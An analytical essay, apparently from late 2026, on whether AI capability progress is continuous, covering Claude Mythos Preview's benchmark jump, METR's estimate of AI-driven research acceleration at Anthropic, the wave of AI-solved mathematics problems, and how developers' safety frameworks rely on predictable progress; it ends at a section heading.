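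The rest comes from the steepness of the fitted line. At 67.4 points a year, two months should bring a gain of 11 points, but the two models are only about 8 points apart on Anthropic's chart. At the old rate, a gain of 8 points again takes about seven months. Five months ahead is therefore the better figure for comparing this release with others, while the change between the two models is better described as seven months of progress in two months.

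### The lead over other developers

Anthropic's trend line contains only its own models. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, estimated Mythos Preview's position among the best models from all developers, using public benchmark results and Epoch AI's code:

| Method | Estimated public ECI score | Months ahead of all developers' trend |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's usual benchmarks, where scores exist | 160.35 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
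| The same, with a better coding test and a few additions | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| Conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |

On the AECI, the same analysis puts the model 5 to 7 months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. The two results are compatible if Anthropic had been behind the field. Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on the public index, which the figures in the table place one to two months behind the trend for all developers at the time. Anthropic's best model therefore went from slightly behind the field to slightly ahead of it, a larger change for the company than for the field. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* likewise reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on the public index.

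Analysts disagree about which comparison matters. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the release, Ramez Naam also converted the AECI scores to the public scale and concluded that the field as a whole had not accelerated, but Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the conversion was meaningful. The commentary argues for comparing Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. Those models scored below their real ability on the public index, and Mythos Preview presumably shares their weaknesses, so catching up on that index is itself a break in the trend.

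Both comparisons are relevant to the continuity premise. A safety team at Anthropic extrapolates mainly from Anthropic's own models, so the release was well outside its forecast. Governments and software companies have to prepare for the best model from any developer, so the surprise was much smaller for them, at least in general capability.

Individual benchmarks are a poor guide because the largest gain is also the most suspect. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, which *How good is Mythos?* puts ten months ahead of trend. But OpenAI had found flaws in at least 82 of the test's 500 problems, many of which would reject correct answers. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of them, which suggests that it had memorised some solutions. Anthropic denies that memorisation is the main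 reason for the model's gains on such tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer and better test, the model was about three months ahead of trend, though Anthropic's detector found signs of memorisation there too.

According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview was the first model to pass the 16-hour limit of what METR can reliably measure, so METR's time horizons don't settle whether its capability gain was abrupt or smooth.

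### Epoch AI's cyber index

Mythos Preview attracted most attention for its ability to attack software, where its lead was larger. It was 7 months ahead on Epoch AI's cyber index (90% interval 3 to 13), an estimate based on about fifteen benchmarks and a linear trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon after, was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5). The two intervals overlap slightly.

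The index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Epoch AI considers the gain in exploit development clear. For instance, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, while the later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%.

It is much less certain that the model was a large advance at finding flaws. Epoch AI found no public benchmark of this skill that was still hard enough for the best models, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for vulnerabilities, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with a similar budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several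 AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Other users reported fewer false alarms than before, which may be the more practical improvement.

*How good is Mythos?* had reached a different conclusion about cybersecurity a month earlier. Its pooled estimates were only 0.75 months ahead for Mythos Preview and 1.36 months ahead for GPT-5.5. The optimistic end of its range for Mythos Preview was 2.6 months, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

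Epoch AI offers two reasons for disagreements of this kind. Some published results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that partners received in April. Scores on several benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which hides differences between strong models. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, though the May analysis treats the scores there (83.1% for Mythos Preview and 81.8% for GPT-5.5) as its best evidence against a large jump. In May, no model had completed the harder of two simulated networks at the UK AI Security Institute. The stronger April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model scored zero.

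Epoch AI used harder tests and the right version of the model, so its estimate is probably more accurate. But the estimate depends a good deal on those harder tests, since four benchmarks account for much of the lead.

### Explanations for the jump

The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview was a bigger model. *Claude Mythos #3* says that it was larger than the Opus models and that Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully. Anthropic also charged five times as much per token as for Opus 4.6, which suggests a larger model but doesn't prove it. The best available comparison is Opus 4.7, which came out at almost the same time and presumably benefited from much of the same research, yet was close to the earlier trend. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* concludes that the extra size put Mythos Preview above trend.

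Anthropic instead attributes the gains it can identify to human research, and interviewed the people involved to confirm that they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. It won't describe the research publicly because competitors could use it, though it gave some outside reviewers more detail. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public. The company had an interest in the answer, because if AI had doubled progress, that would have crossed a threshold in its safety policy.

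The two accounts may describe the same event. If researchers discovered how to make a larger model worthwhile, the gain would have required both the discovery and the size. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that Mythos Preview was on trend for its size, but that the renewed ability to increase size was "effectively a trend break".

The make-up of the AECI probably explains part of the lead. It relies on the benchmarks Anthropic tracks internally, and a company may improve most on what it measures. This can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.7 was almost on trend on the same index.

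*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic was going through a change OpenAI had already been through. The slope of the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but only OpenAI's models began improving faster then. Anthropic's slope doubled in late 2025. If large-scale reasoning training reached Anthropic later, each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. This plausibly explains the slope, but not why Anthropic had two models nearly 5 points apart within nine days.

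The size of the lead also depends on how models are dated. *How good is Mythos?* points out that analysts date most models by their general release but date Mythos Preview by its announcement. Anthropic first made a model of this class generally available on 9 June. If Mythos Preview had come out that day with the same score, it would have been about three months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend line instead of five. But Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February, and dating Mythos Preview by internal use would make it look further ahead unless analysts redated the other models too.

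This evidence can't test the continuity premise, because Anthropic has not published the training compute for any of these models. If Mythos Preview used five times as much compute as Opus 4.6, in line with its price, that would equal about 14 months of the industry's usual fourfold annual growth. The index rose by only about seven months' worth of progress, so the gain would have been smaller than expected for the compute. If Mythos Preview used little more compute than Opus 4.6, the gain was a jump in Google DeepMind's sense, unless the research behind it was unusually expensive.

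METR later saw Anthropic's training compute figures, so an outsider could in principle run the test, but most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is redacted. METR did say it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that this may refer only to the change in slope, so there could still have been a one-off increase in compute at Mythos Preview.

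### An outlier, a level shift or a faster trend

The models released after Mythos Preview help distinguish three possibilities. It could have been an outlier, after which Anthropic's best models would return to the old trend. It could have been a level shift, after which they would improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. Or it could have been the first sign of a faster trend.

Within about a month of the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos Preview on several general tests. On a test of command-line work, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% and Mythos Preview scored 82%. GPT-5.5 was not close in exploit development, however. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 fit Anthropic's earlier trend, but both were less capable than Mythos Preview, so they are weak evidence of where the company's best models were heading.

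Claude Mythos 5 was a better test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June gives it 161.3 points, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks almost exactly matches the old rate of 13.6 points a year. The table below compares the new score with the score each possibility implies, calculated from Mythos Preview's score and its 5.8-point lead over the old trend line. The figures are approximate because Anthropic refits the whole index for each report.

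| Possibility | Expected score for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Outlier (back to the old line) | 155.5 |
| Level shift (old rate from the new level) | 161.3 |
| Faster trend (twice the old rate) | 163.6 |
| Measured | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) |

Anthropic interpreted this as the old trend having "simply shifted up" and argued that Mythos 5 would have moved further from the line if gains had been feeding into one another. METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability, but judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance.

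The measurement is evidence against an outlier, but it only weakly favours a level shift over a faster trend, since both predictions are well within the error bars. Nine weeks was too short to distinguish the two, because the expected scores at the old rate and at twice that rate differ by only about 2 points after nine weeks, compared with about 8 after seven months.

### Unreleased models

By November 2026, the evidence looked different, partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that was better than Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). METR's November chart added several such models.

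Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could still fit a single step at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but that adding the internal models rules this out. He reports that including the latest internal models raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9 times. METR's broader conclusion that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled also rests on evidence that it could not publish.

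A jump in capability can occur alongside faster progress. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. This slope is lower than METR's because the jump accounts for some of the rise. On this view, METR's data rule out a jump alone but not one combined with faster progress. Epoch AI found the same combination when it compared reasoning models with conventional ones.

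The smaller models caught up too. dprkay's line through only the recent Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line, and Opus 5.5 is close to the Mythos line. This may be because Anthropic trained the later Opus models on the outputs of Mythos models. If so, the advantage from the jump spread beyond the largest and most expensive model.

Adding unreleased models only at the recent end of a series would steepen it artificially, because Anthropic must also have had better models in 2024 and 2025 than those it had released. The effect is probably small, since dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate, for two of the internal models that share a date with a public one. The error bars are large enough that dprkay doesn't rule out noise. When METR included all developers' models, its estimate fell from 1.9 to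 1.4 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The best current interpretation is that capabilities jumped in April and then improved faster than before, though the jump is more certain than the faster improvement. For months, the public record was consistent with a single jump, while Anthropic's staff could see later models rising further above the earlier trend.

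### Applying the three tolerances

Most of the gains were well short of a leap from chance to above 90%. For example, the record on Humanity's Last Exam without web search rose from 46.4% to 56.8%. Some successes that looked sudden had visible precursors. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the easier of the UK AI Security Institute's two simulated networks, but Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the network's 32 steps in its best attempt. *Claude Mythos #3* quotes Scott Alexander as noting that scores on the Cybench benchmark took eighteen months to climb from 17% to 100%.

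The closest case to a violation is developing exploits for Firefox. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably on a later test of the same skill. The result is limited because almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out several of the browser's defences. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws. Google DeepMind's test requires that inputs grew by the usual amount between the two models, and nobody outside Anthropic can say whether they did.

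Intermediate versions existed. An early version was about level with GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, and the April version was much stronger. Anthropic saw signs of unusually strong general ability during training and held its first 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access. The jump was therefore somewhat smaller for people inside the company, who could watch the model improve, than for everyone else.

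Surprises this broad have been infrequent so far. Anthropic's best models had followed one trend line since Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, so Mythos Preview was the first clear break in about two years. Across the industry, the other obvious case was the first reasoning models, 19 months earlier. This rarity would be less reassuring if faster progress brought such releases closer together. Anthropic's response to this one, including the restricted release, was already unusual for the company.

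It is harder to judge whether the gain was general. On Anthropic's index, the lead was larger than the uncertainty in the model's score, and the gains extended beyond software to tests of expert knowledge and reading scientific figures. That would exceed the tolerance if the inputs were on trend. But on the public index for all developers, the lead was within or close to the margin of error, and on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, the model was on trend. Exploit development, which turns software flaws into attacks, was the outlier, with the sharpest gain. Google DeepMind tolerates a sudden gain in one skill because a model's other weaknesses should limit the damage. But Mythos Preview, like earlier models, was already strong at finding the flaws.

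## AI-assisted research: faster progress and sudden waves of results

Anthropic credited Claude Mythos Preview to human researchers, but by October 2026 METR thought AI was probably the main reason the company's models were still improving faster than before. AI systems also solved many famous mathematical problems within a few months. Both developments are consistent with the continuity premise. Google DeepMind counts automated research as an input, so more research can explain faster progress, but this also makes the premise hard to test. Steadily improving models could have produced the apparently sudden results in mathematics by becoming able to solve many problems of similar difficulty at about the same time.

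### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, Anthropic gave METR metrics on both main stages of training, figures for the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and its own forecasts. METR had to request each item separately, and Anthropic refused a few requests. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Its full report runs to about 100 pages, but only a shortened, redacted version is public.

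METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 29 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

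Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is not real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

How much faster progress has become is a separate question from how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR illustrates this with invented data. Suppose a quantity used to double every year and now grows ninefold, but would grow threefold if nobody could use AI. For exponential growth, the acceleration is the ratio of the logarithms:

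- compared with the past: ln 9 / ln 2 = 3.2
- because of AI: ln 9 / ln 3 = 2

Outsiders can observe the first ratio, but the second depends on a guess about what would have happened without AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If that means 80% of the extra 14 points a year, the index would be rising by about 18 points a year without AI, and AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This leaves some room for the theory, described in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

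AI seems to contribute mostly by speeding up people's work. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

Nobody outside the two organisations can check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Publishing it might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies' goodwill for future access.

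The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in mid-July. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

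### Agents doing research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. A gain of 23 points in seven months is large, but it is not a sudden jump from failure to success. Success rates also differed widely between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also highlights this contrast.

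These differences limit the overall speed-up. If agents did half of a project's work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, the project would still take half as long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", but said that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from rising as fast as the company's measures of activity.

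By one of those measures, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that the figure measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. It therefore doesn't show that research was going three or four times as fast. Even as a measure of input it is crude, since an hour of an agent's time may be worth far more or far less than an hour of a researcher's.

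### How progress can explode without a jump

Google DeepMind's plan includes a simple model of what happens when AI does the research:

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^γ, with γ = λ − β + 1

Here A is the level of AI technology, c is the amount of computation, and θ is a constant. λ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the speed, and less than 1 if researchers get in one another's way. β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find as the technology advances.

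The equation assumes that progress per unit of time is θ · (research effort)^λ · A^(1−β), a common form in growth economics. It also assumes that when AI does the research, the effort is c · A, because better technology gets more research out of the same computation. Substituting c · A for research effort gives A^λ · A^(1−β), or A^(λ−β+1).

If computation stays fixed, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. When λ and β are equal, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When β is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last. When λ is larger, each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth is faster than exponential.

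The next table uses λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so γ is 1.5. The numbers are only illustrative, and the first doubling is set to take a year. The last column shows all research effort to date, human and automated, assuming earlier progress followed the same rule.

| Level of technology | Months since the start | Time taken by the latest doubling | Total research effort (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | 1 |
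| 2 | 12 | 12 months | 1.4 |
| 4 | 20.5 | 8.5 months | 2 |
| 8 | 26.5 | 6 months | 2.8 |
| 16 | 30.7 | 4.2 months | 4 |
| 32 | 33.7 | 3 months | 5.7 |
| 1,024 | 39.7 | 16 days | 32 |

The technology level, A, takes a year to double at first and about two weeks to double at the end. (The equation makes A infinite after 41 months, so the equation must stop being realistic before then.) But every doubling takes the same 41% increase in total effort, because A is the square of total effort.

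The continuity premise would survive this explosion, but a developer that had planned around the calendar would be overwhelmed.

Small changes to the assumptions remove the explosion. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and the computation for their experiments matter equally. Holding the supply of that computation fixed roughly corresponds to lowering λ from 1 to 0.5. With β still at 0.5, the technology then doubles once a year indefinitely. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A doubled pace also isn't enough to determine which version of the equation applies, because a one-off improvement in tools could have the same effect.

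### Why this makes the premise hard to refute

A believer in continuity can attribute any speed-up to extra research effort unless someone measures that effort separately. The best public estimate for Anthropic shows the problem. Cotra reasons in three steps:

1. If overall progress has doubled because of better methods, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times, since training compute also contributes to progress and hasn't sped up.
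2. Labour is only half of what goes into finding better methods, so labour must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the required increase may be around 10 times.

On this account, effective labour rose about tenfold while the pace of progress only doubled, which is easily compatible with the premise. But Cotra calculated the rise in labour from the rise in pace, so using the result as evidence for continuity would be circular, though the method is a reasonable way to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. If METR had found that the pace had tripled, the same method would have produced a larger increase in labour, and the result would still have been compatible with the premise.

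The one independent figure comes from Anthropic's staff, who informally report that internal models speed up their work about 12 times. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate. A figure from timed work would be more convincing, since people may misjudge how much a tool helps them.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per researcher workday implies that labour has risen to 4.1 times its earlier level if an agent's day is worth as much as a researcher's, but to only 1.3 times if it is worth a tenth as much. With such a wide range, almost any rate of progress would look continuous on some choice of labour unit.

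The premise is still testable in principle. If a small team did an ordinary amount of work and found a method worth ten times the usual compute, it would clearly have caused a jump. Counting AI as a research input also has some justification, since AI does more research than it used to. But the measurements needed to test the premise are missing.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that could fill much of this gap:

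- the number of researchers;
- how a company divides its computation between different uses;
- the share of research spending that goes on computation and other capital rather than on staff;
- how researchers divide their time;
- controlled trials that compare the work of people and AI systems.

The measures were designed mainly to track automation and its effect on human oversight, but the same data would help test continuity. No single measure would be enough. Headcount leaves out AI agents, and spending reflects prices as well as effort. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher now uses $2,400 of AI a day, and some use as much as $23,000. That shows a large increase in input, but not how much useful research the money buys. Controlled trials come closest to measuring this because they compare what researchers produce with and without AI, but they take the most work.

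A test would also need a formula, chosen in advance, for predicting progress from these inputs. The assumptions in Cotra's model, for example, imply that better methods account for half to two-thirds of normal progress. Suppose trials found that AI had tripled researchers' output, rather than raising it tenfold. Methods should then improve about 1.7 times as fast as before (the square root of 3), and overall progress should be about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. If overall progress had instead doubled, the inputs would not explain the increase, and that would count against the premise.

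METR's current estimate could not settle even that case, because its range of 1.3 to 3 includes 1.4. So the test needs better measurements of capability as well as effort. It also matters that the company can't adjust the formula afterwards, because raising the labour exponent from 0.5 to 0.8 would remove more than half of the discrepancy.

An evaluator with METR's access could run such a test privately, but companies may not cooperate. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety.

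### The 2026 wave of solved mathematical problems

Mathematics has a more public record, because anyone can see which famous problems are still open. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, so the recent pace was 16 times that of the best earlier year.

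One advantage of this method is that djbinder did not choose the problems by hand. But mentions measure how much attention a problem gets, not how hard it is. They also probably favour problems that stay open for decades, so the list may leave out many that people solved quickly and so understate the earlier record. And the count is by date, so like METR's plot it does not measure inputs.

The wave took several months to build:

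| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| February | AI systems solve over half of ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof |
| May | An internal OpenAI model finds a counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture of 1946 |
| June | Across four AI systems, seven of ten problems in a second First Proof batch get a passing grade |
| August | OpenAI publishes solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade |
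| October | OpenAI publishes results on 372 open problems in one day |
| November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proves the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models |

*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports the February result, and *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports the June one. The two batches are not strictly comparable, because people helped some of the systems in February, while the organisers ran the June test themselves. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes the May counterexample as the first historically significant one of its kind.

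A list of successes can mislead if nobody knows how many attempts failed. Willison (2026) made this point about the August results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000 in computation, but did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems for the October release. The model got results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. Of those 372, it solved 63% completely (about 6% of all the problems it tried) and proved special cases of another 27%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. The difference shows how strongly such rates depend on which problems a company tries.

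The gain was also broad, at least within mathematics, and did not come mainly from searching for counterexamples. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder likewise found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### How steady progress can produce a burst

Suppose the difficulties of a large set of problems follow a bell curve, with most near the average and few at either end. A model solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability. Its ability starts 2.5 standard deviations below the average difficulty and rises by half a standard deviation each period.

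| Period | Ability relative to average difficulty | Share solved so far | Newly solved in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 0.6% | |
| 2 | −2.0 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| 3 | −1.5 | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| 4 | −1.0 | 15.9% | 9.2% |
| 5 | −0.5 | 30.9% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 0 | 50.0% | 19.1% |

Ability rises by the same amount each period, but the model solves nine times as many new problems in the fifth period as in the second. Someone who counted only solved problems would see almost no new solutions at first and then a sudden wave. The seventh period would bring as many new solutions as the sixth, and the number would fall from the eighth onward because few problems are that much harder than average.

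The burst is even sharper if nobody tries the problems at first. If a company waits until period 4 to give its models the whole set, the record goes from zero to 15.9% in one day, even though a model could have solved some of them three periods earlier. Something like this probably happened in October, when OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Part of that spike reflects when the company decided to try 4,000 problems and when to publish.

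### Threshold or jump?

djbinder's count can be fitted to the bell curve. A model that solves 32 of 100 problems is about 0.47 standard deviations below their average difficulty. If AI could have solved only one of them at the start of the six months, its ability then was 2.33 below. It therefore rose by about 1.9 standard deviations, or half a standard deviation roughly every seven weeks.

A steady rise of 1.9 standard deviations would be fast, but it would not need a jump. However, two data points are consistent with almost any path between them. Ability could equally have stayed flat for five months and then risen by 1.9 standard deviations with one new model. The bell curve shows that a burst of results is not evidence of a jump, but it doesn't rule one out.

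The order of events suggests that the models improved gradually. They were solving ordinary research problems in February, months before most of the famous ones were solved, and the unit-distance result came two and a half months before OpenAI's ten. A sudden jump would more likely have made both kinds of problem solvable at about the same time. However, the companies used internal models whose release dates and training compute outsiders mostly don't know, and press announcements are a poor substitute for testing each model on the same problems.

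Some of the evidence also fits the simple model badly. The Riemann hypothesis was solved within six months of the unit-distance conjecture, although the most famous problems should have been solved last if they were the hardest. The October release included solutions to 90 (18%) of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), about twice the success rate on all 4,000 problems. That list ranks problems by having language models compare their importance in pairs, so it doesn't measure difficulty. Perhaps important problems are not much harder for AI than obscure ones, or perhaps they come with more earlier work for a model to build on. In either case the bell curve would still apply, but a problem's fame would be a poor guide to where it lies on the curve.

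Companies could settle much of this by giving the same set of problems to a series of older and newer models, with the same amount of computation per attempt. If ability rose steadily, each model should solve somewhat more problems than the last, and the gains should follow the bell curve. If ability jumped, one model should solve far more than the one before it. Older models are especially useful because they finished training before the solutions existed and can't have memorised them.

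Running one older model on all 4,000 problems would not be very expensive. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computation behind each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, the full run would cost $400,000 to $4 million. Testing the continuity premise itself would also require the companies to disclose how much training compute and research effort separated one model from the next.

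## What the evidence means for safety plans that rely on continuity

The continuity premise matters most between tests, when developers rely on extrapolation. A developer that tests every model before release will notice even an unexpected jump in capability, but it may not have the right safeguards ready. Continuity therefore mainly gives developers time to prepare, and a developer can partly do without it if it is willing to delay releasing a finished model. The premise gives much weaker grounds for expecting dangerous behaviour to appear gradually, which is what its critics worry about most.

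### Test intervals and safety margins in the companies' rules

Google DeepMind puts the misuse part of its plan into practice through Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026). The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could help cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google assesses each new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company, though it may exempt low-risk releases to a few trusted testers. It fully reassesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier judgment that the risk was acceptable.

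Google sets an alert threshold for each critical level, which is meant to trigger an alert if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer but doesn't say how large it is. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. A single large jump is harder to allow for, because one model could pass both the alert threshold and the critical level at once.

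Google also leaves some safeguards undecided until a model reaches the level that requires them, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. Waiting is reasonable if the alert comes months ahead but risky otherwise. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement that still depends on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

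The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how the company's earlier numerical rules disappeared. The original 2023 policy called for full tests at least every three months and a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the interval to a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of improvements made after the main training run. The three-month rule had led teams to test often instead of well. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer because the science of testing was too immature to support a specific size.

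On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also admits that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. A month after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, the company wrote that it considered the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but that it might need quantitative predictions in future. It was using the continuity premise to excuse not having measured the margin.

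Under its current policy, version 3.4, Anthropic reports on risk mainly at regular intervals, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

Testing at compute intervals fits the premise better than testing at calendar intervals, because Google DeepMind expects progress to be continuous relative to inputs, not time. Anthropic gives an example in which compute and methods each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A fourfold increase then takes about 7.6 months. If the pace of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the same increase takes 3.8 months. A compute interval would automatically bring the next test forward, whereas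 a six-month interval would have to cover twice as much progress. However, using a compute interval requires someone to estimate how much better methods add to effective compute, which is a weakness.

Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the honesty but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The change matters for plans that rely on continuity because pausing is the fallback when a safety margin turns out to be too small,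 and Anthropic now makes fewer unconditional promises to pause.

OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* openly adopts the continuity premise. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and plans to learn from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the detailed rules and tracks three areas of dangerous capability. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach.

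OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but it dropped that promise in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The current version of its Preparedness Framework instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a stronger requirement than before. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the two versions, finds the new structure more sensible. But it argues that the document is less of a commitment because OpenAI generally doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

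All these margins depend on tests that can still measure how far a model is from danger. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. The company therefore based its judgment about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. A survey may well be right about the current model, but 16 opinions are hard to extrapolate to the next one.

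### A worked example: a margin of six months

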